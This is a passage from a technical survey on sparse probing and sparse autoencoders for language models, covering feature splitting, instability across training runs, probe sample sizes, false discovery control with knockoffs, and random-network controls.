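More training data helped some methods but not others. One classical method alternates between solving the lasso and updating the dictionary. With 100 features, its correlation with the true features rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 samples. A standard autoencoder's correlation levelled off at around 0.4, even with 100,000 samples.

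The poor results at 5,000 features may partly reflect a lack of data. The experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training samples, so with 5,000 features, each feature was active in only about ten samples. In the smaller problem, the classical method reached only 0.5 with ten activations per feature. SAEs for language models train on hundreds of millions of tokens, so these error rates should not be assumed to apply to them. The equivalent error cannot be measured directly in a real network because nobody knows the true directions.

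### Features that split

Even a perfectly trained dictionary may use different units from the ones an experimenter has in mind. In a well-known example, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had separate latents for base64 digits, base64 letters, and base64 that encodes ASCII characters.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the training objective itself causes this. The objective is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents. Dorrell proves that at an optimum, no latent is active only when another one is. A general latent for base64 therefore cannot coexist with one that is active only on some base64 text.

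Suppose an input activates the general latent with value g and the specific one with value s, each with a direction of length 1. The penalty is proportional to g + s. A single latent pointing along the combined direction could reconstruct the same vector with a value equal to the vector's length, which is less than g + s unless the two directions coincide. Training therefore favours changing the specific latent to cover both and switching the general latent off on those inputs, which researchers call absorption. A probe that uses only the general latent will miss exactly those inputs.

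Splitting changes k without any change in the network. Identifying a single base64 latent in a dictionary of 16,384 latents takes 14 bits. If a dictionary three times as wide splits that latent into three, identifying all three takes about 44 bits. Each of the three is active on only some of the positive examples, so the rarest can determine how many samples are needed. Dorrell finds that in the limit of very wide dictionaries, splitting continues until every direction in the data has its own latent, so there is no width beyond which the support stops changing.

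Dorrell also checked whether trained SAEs met the conditions for an optimum. They did on their training data, but fell further short as the test data became less like it. This is a concern for probing, because a labelled dataset of, say, parliamentary speeches may be quite unlike the general text used to train the SAE.

### Different runs, different latents

Dictionaries trained with different random seeds can also differ, as Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. The researchers counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Most latents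 reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

The criterion is loose, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Even so, if each of five latents reappeared independently with probability 0.75, a second run would contain all five only 24 per cent of the time.

How often features recur across training runs depends heavily on the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on a small Pythia model at each of several sparsity levels. After a billion tokens, 64 per cent of latents had a match in both other runs when 64 were active at a time, 56 per cent when 128 were active, and 3 per cent when 256 were. More training generally raised the share at the two sparser settings. All the runs saw the data in the same order, which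 probably made matches more likely. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier result for the larger Llama 3 8B, where two runs shared only 30 per cent of their features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that fail to recur are not just noise, because together they span much the same lower-dimensional subspace in every run. The axes within that subspace seem to differ from run to run. They reproduced this in synthetic data, where SAEs recovered the subspace that contained the true features but not the individual features. The rotation problem therefore also arises within the dictionary. If a label's direction lies in such a subspace, it may match one latent in one run and be spread over many in another.

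Removing unstable latents worsened GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. A random sample of 3,000 tokens would therefore include about 5 activations of a typical unstable latent and 13 of a typical stable one, so unstable latents are also harder to recover from labels.

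Even if two SAEs learn the same dictionary, they may activate different latents on the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data always give almost the same dictionary and almost the same latent values, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee this. There is a dictionary for which any continuous encoder that uses all the latents can be replaced by another encoder that reconstructs the activations within the same error but activates a different set of latents on some inputs.

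Nelson and colleagues prove that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are nearly identifiable if they reconstruct the activations well, if latents active on the same input or on any pair of inputs have nearly perpendicular directions, and if the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In practice, ordinary TopK SAEs fell well short of near identifiability. On Pythia-160M, matched latents from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 40 per cent (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). This means that, with 40 latents active in each run, the two runs agreed on about 23. Allowing latents to take negative values raised the overlap to 63 per cent. A more powerful encoder gave almost perfect agreement on synthetic data but slightly reduced agreement on Pythia, possibly because the encoder was harder to train.

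### The support in an estimated dictionary

Once the dictionary is trained and fixed, its latents are candidate units like any others. The support is a set of latents in that dictionary, and the sample-size bounds apply to it under the same assumptions as for neurons. More labels make the support easier to find, but they cannot show that these latents correspond to the network's own features or that another training run would produce the same ones. A report that "latents 812 and 9,045 carry the label" therefore means little unless it names the SAE.

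Exact recovery is also limited to the latents in the dictionary. If the network's feature is missing from it, even a perfect decoder can only return the latents that best substitute for that feature, much as a probe restricted to near copies would.

To depend less on one training run, experimenters can repeat the selection with dictionaries trained from different seeds and report only the latents that recur. If the latents differ, experimenters can still compare directions. For each dictionary, they multiply each selected latent's decoder direction by the difference in its mean activation between the classes, then add the results. If these sums agree across runs but the selected latents do not, the evidence supports a direction in the network but no particular division of it into latents.

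Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the directions that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues could predict fairly well from a single run which latents would recur. Given a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, a ranking based on six simple statistics placed the stable one higher about 87 per cent of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur, which surprised the researchers.

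Crowded latents have similar directions but not necessarily similar activations, so they may not be especially hard to tell apart in a probe. For stable latents, the typical correlation between a latent's activations and those of its nearest neighbour was at most 0.03. The near copies that increase the sample sizes needed for neurons may therefore be less common among these latents. Before looking at any labels, an experimenter could use the six statistics to remove latents that are unlikely to recur.

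## Predictive accuracy and recovery in probing experiments

Experimenters usually judge a sparse probe by how well it predicts the labels of new examples, and they have measured how this accuracy changes with the number of units, the number of examples and the type of unit. But a probe can come close to its best accuracy with far fewer examples than it needs to find the right units. Few experimenters have checked whether a new sample would lead to the same units, and apparently no one has published a test of whether sparse probes on a language model's activations find a support that the experimenter has planted.

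### The 2023 sweep over k

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each feature while reducing the number of neurons a probe could use from 256 to 1. For each model, they took the layer with the highest held-out F1 score and averaged the scores over the features in each category. Larger models needed fewer neurons to predict programming languages and facts about people. Model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words, and for some simple text properties the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Larger models may split a coarse property into finer ones, for example by using separate neurons for the different reasons a word might be in capitals.

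The datasets ranged from 1,438 sequences for grammatical features to 167,959 for compound words, or about 8,000 for each of 21 compounds. Each task used the same dataset for every value of k, so the sweep shows how accuracy depends on k at a single sample size.

For compound words, Gurnee and colleagues also plotted the held-out logistic loss, which is lower when a probe gives the correct labels higher probabilities. The loss fell steadily as k grew, then stopped falling at a kink. They suggest that the kink may indicate how many neurons represent the feature, but it could also come from the sample size. A neuron with weight w in the log-odds reduces the loss by at most about w²/8 nats. Adding the best-fitting of p irrelevant neurons to a probe trained on n examples raises the held-out loss by about (log p)/n. With 8,000 examples and the 8,192 neurons in a layer of the model they used, the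 two amounts are equal at a weight of about 0.1. Neurons with smaller weights would not show up in the curve, however many there were, and more examples would move the kink to a larger k.

Accuracy at different values of k also has more than one interpretation. Suppose a probe predicts poorly with one neuron but well with three. The three neurons may represent the feature in superposition, with each also responding to unrelated inputs. They may represent narrower features, such as players of three different sports, that together make up the label "athlete". The label may also be a composition, as "living female footballer" combines being alive, being female and playing football. Three independently noisy readings of one feature would give the same pattern. If the class means for each neuron are two standard deviations apart, one neuron predicts a balanced label with 84 per cent accuracy,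 and the sum of all three predicts it with 96 per cent.

Precision and recall help distinguish some of these cases. In the union, one neuron has high precision but low recall, because it activates for only some of the athletes. In the composition, the neuron for being female activates for every living female footballer but also for many other people, so it has high recall and low precision. Superposition can produce the same result, and all the compound-word neurons in the study had higher recall than precision. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together, since in a union only one is active for each athlete, but this check does not separate superposition from composition. The support has three neurons in every case, so even recovering it exactly would not show what they represent.

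### SAE latents against dense probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents make better inputs for a probe than the activations themselves. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or a sentence is grammatical. For each prompt, they recorded the residual stream of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose means differed most between the two classes, from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. The five baseline methods, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, started from the full residual stream.

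In their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated how a practitioner would choose a probing method. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus SAE probes, and compared the two choices on test data. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Validation data would mislead when labels were wrong or test data was shifted, so in those cases they compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe.

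| Condition | What varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample balanced data | up to 1,024 training examples | validation favoured an SAE probe on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | no average gain at any size |
| Imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 per cent of training labels flipped | no average gain |
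| Shifted test data | 8 tasks with changes such as translation | often worse than logistic regression |

Kantamneni and colleagues found the same lack of improvement in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, where they repeated every condition except shifted data. SAE probes did somewhat better when they used each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, beating a last-token baseline on 19.6 per cent of 60 tasks, compared with 2.2 per cent for last-token SAE probes. Their success rate fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines could also combine information across tokens.

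These results are surprising if the latents are close to the model's own features. With isotropic noise, finding one strongly responding unit takes far fewer labels than finding a dense direction. If one latent had carried each label cleanly, SAE probes should have had a large advantage with small training sets. One explanation is that many labels depend on several latents or on something missing from the dictionary. Another is that real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which makes a dense probe easier to train than it would be with isotropic noise. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even the model's true features might help a probe only a little.

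The study does not test recovery, because nobody knows which latents truly carry the labels. But counting the possible sets of latents shows how much prediction and recovery can differ. Identifying 16 latents out of 16,384 takes about 180 bits, and identifying 128 takes about 1,075. The largest training set has 1,024 binary labels, which provide at most 1,024 bits. If 128 latents carried a label and every set of that size were equally likely, no method would have a realistic chance of identifying the full set from that much data. Yet probes trained on that many examples generally predicted better when they used more latents.

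Even a correctly recovered support might reflect how the dataset was built. One latent was the best single predictor for three different news topics and for whether a passage was short, with an AUC of at least 0.988 each time. Kantamneni and colleagues attributed its success to prompt length. Another latent distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, apparently because it responded to punctuation and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. More examples from the same datasets would only make a probe more likely to select these latents.

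Probes with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. In the grammar dataset, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the original labels. A single latent, a 128-latent probe and a dense probe had about the same accuracy when the vote replaced the original labels. But on the examples where the two differed, the single latent matched the vote most often and the dense probe least often.

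### Learning curves for dense probes

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how quickly probes learn three properties of conversations: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of them and tested the probes on 14 collections, each of a different kind of conversation.

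The AUC columns in the table are for Gemma-3-27B-IT, using prompts that described the kinds of conversation in the test data. Each range covers the four generators that received these prompts. The half-gain size is the number of examples at which a fitted curve has made half of its total improvement. The table gives median half-gain sizes, and the medians for mixed kinds also include curves from less detailed prompts. With only the detailed prompts, the median for following instructions was about 100.

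| Property | AUC with 80 examples | AUC with 590 examples | Half-gain size, mixed kinds | Half-gain size, one kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.91–0.93 | 0.93–0.95 | 22 | 7 |
| Harmful reply | 0.80–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | 22 | 7 |
| Follows the instruction | 0.60–0.80 | 0.71–0.93 | 164 | 11 |

The three properties are about equally easy to learn within a single kind of conversation. They differ greatly on mixed data because examples of one kind often don't help with another. When Checkervarty removed the training examples of the kind being tested, the rest still provided 95 per cent of the improvement for high-stakes situations, but only two thirds for following instructions. The total number of examples can therefore be misleading when a label covers several kinds of text, because each kind may need its own examples.

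These probes use every dimension of the residual stream, so there is no selected subset of dimensions to check. But the curves show that a plateau in accuracy is weak evidence of having found the best direction. The high-stakes probes levelled off at 0.93 to 0.95 as the number of synthetic training conversations grew, while probes of the same type reached 0.98 when trained on the same kinds of real conversations as the test data.

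### Neurons against transcoder features

According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), high sparse-probing accuracy at small k is usually interpreted to mean that a concept aligns with a few latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a case where this interpretation fails. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to compute a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed neurons and transcoder features on the same 113 tasks as Kantamneni and colleagues, with k from 1 to 32. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

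| Model | Neurons, k = 1 | Transcoder, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 4 | Transcoder, k = 4 | Neurons, k = 16 | Transcoder, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.888 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.899 | 0.888 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.902 | 0.877 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.897 | 0.854 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

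The numbers are average AUCs. Neurons did at least as well as transcoder features for every model and every k tested. All the values are probably a little too high because Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer for each task by its test score, but they did this for both neurons and transcoder features.

The transcoders did better mainly at detecting two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a larger test with 1,500 phrases, whose negative examples contained only one of the two words. Neurons still had a mean AUC of 0.988. The researchers then took the best single unit for each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most strongly in a large general corpus. In Gemma 3 4B, this text contained the phrase for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons.

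This test is strict because a neuron could respond to the phrase and still respond more strongly to something else. Even so, the results show that a unit can separate a phrase from carefully chosen negatives without being a dedicated detector for it. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had identical AUCs, but the features selected from one passed the test for 21.7 per cent of phrases and those from the other for 2.6 per cent.

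### Why accuracy levels off first

Once a sample is large enough to rule out poor predictors, the remaining candidates may predict almost equally well. Choosing among them then hardly changes accuracy but can still require many more labeled examples.

Suppose one neuron carries a balanced label, with class means two standard deviations apart, and 20 irrelevant neurons are noisy copies of it, each correlated with it at 0.99 within each class. An experimenter selects the neuron whose class means differ most, then repeats the experiment on a fresh sample. The accuracy column assumes the best threshold for the selected neuron.

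| Labelled examples | Average accuracy | Chance of selecting the right neuron | Chance that two samples select the same neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.9% | under 1% | 5% |
| 300 | 83.9% | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 78% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 84.1% | over 99% | over 99% |

Accuracy rises by only 0.2 percentage points between 100 and 3,000 examples, while the selected neuron goes from almost always wrong to almost always right. The 0.2-point gain would be too small to detect on a test set of 2,000 examples, where the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.8 points.

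A probe can also predict accurately while missing a weak unit, even when the units are uncorrelated. In the earlier example of four strong neurons and a weak fifth, leaving out the fifth lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but finding it takes at least 41,000 labels.

### Planting a known support

An experimenter can measure recovery directly by generating labels from units chosen in advance. The test uses a real network's activations, so it includes their correlations and heavy tails.

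1. Record a layer's activations on a large corpus.
2. Choose k units at random and generate labels from them with a logistic model. Set the weights so that a probe's accuracy is similar to its accuracy on the real task.
3. Draw n examples from separate documents and run the complete selection procedure, including any shortlisting.
4. Record the held-out accuracy, whether the selected set is exactly right, and the shares of missed and false units.
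5. Repeat this for many planted sets, sample sizes and minimum signals.

Nobody has to label any text, so n can be much larger than in an ordinary probing dataset. The earlier calculations for independent neurons also provide a baseline. In those calculations, ranking by mean difference needs 13,000 examples to find one neuron with a gap of 0.1 among 16,384 in 95 per cent of samples. If it needs 50,000 examples to reach 95 per cent with real activations, the additional examples are due to the activations' correlations and heavy tails.

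A planted support makes recovery easier in some ways, because the label follows the assumed model and depends only on candidate units. A method that fails this test is therefore unlikely to be reliable on real labels at the same sample size and signal strength. Passing it is weaker evidence of reliability, because a real label may depend on units that are harder to distinguish than a random set. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest the more demanding test of probing models trained on board games, where researchers know more about the features the model should represent.

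### Repeating the selection on new samples

For a real label, an experimenter can check whether a method selects the same units from separate samples. If the method finds the true support with probability q, it does so in both of two independent samples with probability q², so the two selected sets must agree at least that often. If they agree exactly in only 25 per cent of pairs, q is at most 50 per cent. High agreement does not prove recovery, because a method can make the same mistake every time. In the earlier three-unit example, ranking by mean difference put the irrelevant unit first in any large sample.

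The common measure of partial agreement is Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes fitting the probe on at least five bootstrap samples, which draw examples from the original dataset with replacement, and treating an average overlap below 0.7 as a warning sign. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.7 means they share about 82 per cent of their units. Two bootstrap samples share about 40 per cent of the original examples, so probes fitted on them will probably agree more than probes fitted on two new datasets would.

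Shortlisting can also inflate the overlap. Two random sets of eight neurons from a layer of 16,384 almost never share a neuron. If both sets come from the same shortlist of 50, they share 1.3 neurons on average. The experimenter should therefore make a new shortlist for each sample.

*RACE* (2026) reports overlap at several sample sizes, although it ranks neurons by functional consistency instead of with a probe. It compares the top 1 per cent of neurons in each layer of a Qwen3 model when ranked on subsets of 378 programming problems and when ranked on all of them. The average overlap was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.71 with 50 and 0.82 with 100. At 0.82, about one in ten of the selected neurons still differed. The overlap had to approach 1 as the subsets grew towards the full set. But if the scores had been pure noise, 100 shared problems would have produced an overlap of only about 0.07, so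 most of the agreement probably reflects real differences between neurons.

Overlap can be much lower when the texts or the measurements change. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compared the neurons that were consistently useful for detecting text from different language models. The average overlap between models was 0.073, which is low but well above the 0.003 expected by chance. The low overlap may not be an error, since text from different models could have different supports. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) used two measures of activation to select neurons that predict false medical answers, and the two lists of 50 neurons had only one to four in common. A report of "the neurons for hallucination" would therefore need to specify the activation measure as well as the dataset.

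### Benchmarks with known features

Several recent benchmarks use synthetic activations with known features, but they mostly test whether an SAE learns the right dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three types of SAE explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong units, just as a probe can predict well with them. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the features in one of the two settings.

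*SynthSAEBench* (2026) is larger and more realistic, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many features form hierarchies, in which some are narrower versions of others. The benchmark matches each SAE latent to a known feature and measures how accurately the latent detects it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.955 for the rarest quarter of features in one run on this benchmark. Rare features can therefore be recovered well, at least in synthetic data.

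The same paper also reports results on Gemma-2-2B activations for an encoder that computes its latents in repeated steps. Sparse-probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps. Scores on a second benchmark, which measures whether changing latents alters one attribute while preserving others, generally improved with more steps. An experimenter who chose the number of steps by probing accuracy would have chosen too few for the second benchmark.

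These benchmarks could also test sparse probes. An experimenter could use a known feature as the label, select latents using increasing numbers of labelled examples, and check how often the selected latents match that feature. Running the test with the true dictionary would measure errors caused by too few labels, and repeating it with a learned dictionary would add errors from the dictionary itself.

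## Limiting false discoveries instead of recovering the exact set

An experimenter who cannot recover the exact support can still aim for a list in which most of the units are relevant. The usual measure is the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the share of selected units that are irrelevant, averaged over repeated samples. An empty list counts as zero. Barber and Candès (2014) explain in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* that if a method with an FDR of at most 10 per cent makes 100 discoveries, one can expect at most about 10 of them to be false, although a particular list can contain more.

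Limiting false discoveries is easier than exact recovery because a method can leave out the weakest relevant units. When the evidence is weak, the method reports fewer units, and reporting none always satisfies the limit. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, chose this goal because they considered error-free recovery "beyond hope" in most problems of interest. Sample size and signal strength still determine the method's power, the share of relevant units it finds.

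### Testing thousands of units

Suppose an experimenter tests each of 32,768 latents for a relation to a label and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability that an irrelevant latent would, by chance, look at least as strongly related to the label as the tested latent does. If every latent is irrelevant, about 1,640 will pass. If 50 are relevant and all of them pass, about 97 per cent of the latents kept are false discoveries.

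The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, so each latent needs a p-value below about 0.0000015. This keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5 per cent, but it misses many weak latents. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank i at which the p-value is at most iq/m, where q is the target FDR. It then selects the first i latents.

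The table shows the results of applying this procedure, with q = 0.1, to a layer of 16,384 independent neurons. Fifty of them are relevant, each with a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between its class means. The last column gives the chance that the 50 neurons with the largest observed gaps are exactly the relevant ones, which is the chance of exact recovery when the experimenter knows k.

| Labelled examples | Relevant neurons selected, of 50 | Irrelevant neurons selected | Chance of exact recovery |
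|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.4 | under 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 19 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 46 | 5 | under 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 50 | 6 | 89% |

With 10,000 examples, the procedure finds nearly all of the relevant neurons, even though exact recovery almost never happens at that sample size. With 3,000 examples, it finds very few, but its list is no less reliable on average.

The procedure needs valid p-values that are independent or dependent only in certain ways, and they must test the right hypothesis. Testing one unit at a time shows whether that unit is associated with the label. In the earlier three-unit example, irrelevant unit 3 had the largest gap between class means, so such a test would correctly find an association and select it. But a unit belongs to the support only if it carries information about the label that the other units do not. Candès and colleagues point out that p-values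 for association are generally invalid for testing membership in the support. They add that for logistic regression with more variables than examples, it is not clear how to get valid p-values for membership at all.

### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès introduced a method that controls the FDR without p-values, for linear models with at least as many observations as variables. Candès and colleagues extended it to any number of variables and any relation between the variables and the response. Their version, model-X knockoffs, compares each unit with a synthetic copy that is related to the label only through the real units. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) sets out the steps.

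1. **Make the copies.** The experimenter generates a copy of every unit from the activations alone, without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of units with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the units and copies unchanged. Each copy therefore has the same correlations with the other units as its original does.
2. **Score each pair.** The experimenter fits a model to the originals and copies together and computes an importance for each, such as the absolute weight in an L1-penalised probe. The score W is the original's importance minus the copy's.
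3. **Set the threshold.** The experimenter selects every unit whose W is at least t, where t is the smallest positive value for which

(1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number of units with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

For an irrelevant unit, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of units with W below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant units have W above t. In the three-unit example, unit 3 ranks above both relevant units by mean difference, but it has no advantage over its copy. The copy has the same correlation of 0.6 with each relevant unit, so it is just as strongly associated with the label.

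If the activations are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the experimenter can draw the copies of an example x from a Gaussian with mean (I − DΣ⁻¹)x and covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D. D is a diagonal matrix that sets how much each copy differs from its original, and 2Σ − D must have no negative eigenvalues. If all variances are 1 and every diagonal entry of D is s, each copy has correlation 1 − s with its original.

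Correlation between units limits s, which reduces power. For two units with correlation 0.5, s can be 1, which makes each copy uncorrelated with its original. For two units with correlation 0.99, an s shared by both can be at most 0.02, so each copy has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. A relevant unit can then hardly score higher than its copy, so the method will probably miss it, although the FDR guarantee still holds.

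The threshold rule also makes the method unsuitable for very small supports. With q = 0.1, the method selects either at least 10 units or none, because the fraction can fall to 0.1 only if at least 10 units have W above t. If the support has five units, at least half of any non-empty list is false, so the guarantee can hold only if the list is empty at least 80 per cent of the time. Leaving out the 1 in the numerator allows shorter lists, but the guarantee then covers a modified rate, whose denominator is the number of selected units plus 1/q. A method that always returned one wrong neuron would meet a 10 per cent target, with a modified rate of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Knockoffs therefore cannot support a claim to have found "the neuron for" a concept at this target.

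### When the distribution is only estimated

The exact guarantee requires independent examples and a known distribution of activations, but no assumption about how the label depends on the activations. This suits probing, because researchers can estimate the distribution from plentiful unlabelled text. Barber and colleagues worked out how much errors in that estimate can raise the FDR.

For each irrelevant unit, they add up a log-ratio over the n examples. It compares the true and assumed distributions of the unit, given all the other units, at the values of the original and its copy. The total is zero if the assumed distribution is correct. For any ε, the FDR is at most

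q·e^ε + the probability that some irrelevant unit's total exceeds ε.

With a 10 per cent target, the bound on the FDR is about 11 per cent if the totals reliably stay below 0.1, and 27 per cent if they can reach 1. Because the log-ratios add up across examples, the same modelling error raises the bound more in a larger sample. An average of 0.001 per example comes to about 4.1 over 4,096 examples, which puts the bound above 100 per cent. The actual FDR may be much lower than this worst-case bound.

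A Gaussian is a poor model of a typical SAE latent, which is exactly zero on many inputs. A Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero, so anyone could tell it from the original without seeing a label. The log-ratio is then infinite, and the theorem gives no useful limit.

The method may still work if the scores depend mainly on averages and covariances, which the copies can match. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) studies whether matching these moments is enough and proves a bound on the FDR that approaches the target as the problem grows. The proof requires the number of irrelevant units scoring above the threshold to be close to the number scoring below its negative. But Barber and colleagues cite simulations with heavy-tailed variables in which matching only the first two moments failed to control the FDR. Heavy tails are common in activations, so an experimenter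 should check the actual FDR, for example by planting a known support in the real latents and counting the false selections.

### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder latents

*Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) uses knockoffs to screen the inputs of neural networks. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies them to internal units. Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on a middle layer of Pythia-70M, and 4,096 movie-review examples labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, made Gaussian knockoff copies of them, and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to all 1,024 variables. With a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, the score threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. The threshold rule implies that at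 most 11 latents scored below −0.158.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 per cent of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest does not follow, because the method limits false selections but not misses. The study's scores suggest that it missed some relevant latents. Only 180 of the 512 scores were zero or negative. If the copies were valid, at least half of the irrelevant latents should be among those 180, so at most about 360 latents should be irrelevant and at least about 150 relevant. A list of 129 with 10 per cent false discoveries would contain only about 116 relevant latents.

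The percentages also apply only to the 512 most active latents, or 1.6 per cent of the dictionary. The guarantee still holds because the shortlist was made without the labels, but selecting a latent now means only that it carries information that the other 511 do not. It may do so only because a more informative latent was too rare to make the shortlist.

The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. The paper states that the guarantee does not assume normality, but the copies are drawn from a Gaussian, and the third-highest-scoring latent, active on only 5.2 per cent of inputs, is far from Gaussian. Enkhbayar also estimated the covariance matrix, which has about 131,000 distinct entries, from the same 4,096 examples used for selection. The theorem of Barber and colleagues assumes that the estimate does not depend on those examples. Estimating the matrix from other text would have avoided this problem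 with little extra work. The copies are also random, and the study reports only one random seed, so it does not show how much the list would change with new copies.

Two other results are weaker evidence than they seem. The average score of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rest, which Enkhbayar takes as a sign of genuine signal. Selection alone would produce part of this difference, since picking the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise gives a ratio of about 2. The paper also reports a training accuracy of 77.4 per cent, but describes it in one place as the result of a probe on the selected latents and in another as the result of a probe on all 1,024 variables. If the second description is right, this is not much better than chance, because an unpenalised linear classifier with 1,024 irrelevant inputs would fit about 72 per cent of 4,096 random labels correctly.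 The study does not report held-out accuracy.

Even a valid list would show only that the latents are associated with the label, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that this does not make them causally important. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) make the same point about error-controlled selection in general. Such selection does not test the effect of intervening on a latent.

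### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found brain regions whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT language model whose weights are random. It runs 300 film-review sentences through the model and averages each layer's activations over the tokens of each sentence. It then tests whether the principal components of these averages, the directions along which they vary most, correlate with sentiment.

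Several components passed the 5 per cent level, which with 300 sentences requires a correlation of only about 0.11. The experiment omitted multiple-testing correction by design, and according to the paper, these weak correlations would probably not survive one. A probe on the same random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and this result is harder to attribute to chance. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to detect words such as "awful". That association is real, and more examples would only make it clearer. Multiple-testing correction cannot remove the association because the correction only protects against chance associations.

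A comparison with random networks tests whether training has added anything. The experimenter repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights and computes

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1),

which is a valid p-value for any B. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. An experimenter who tests 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction at the 5 per cent level therefore needs at least 239 random networks.

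*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests, each with 100 random networks.

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT | every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks |
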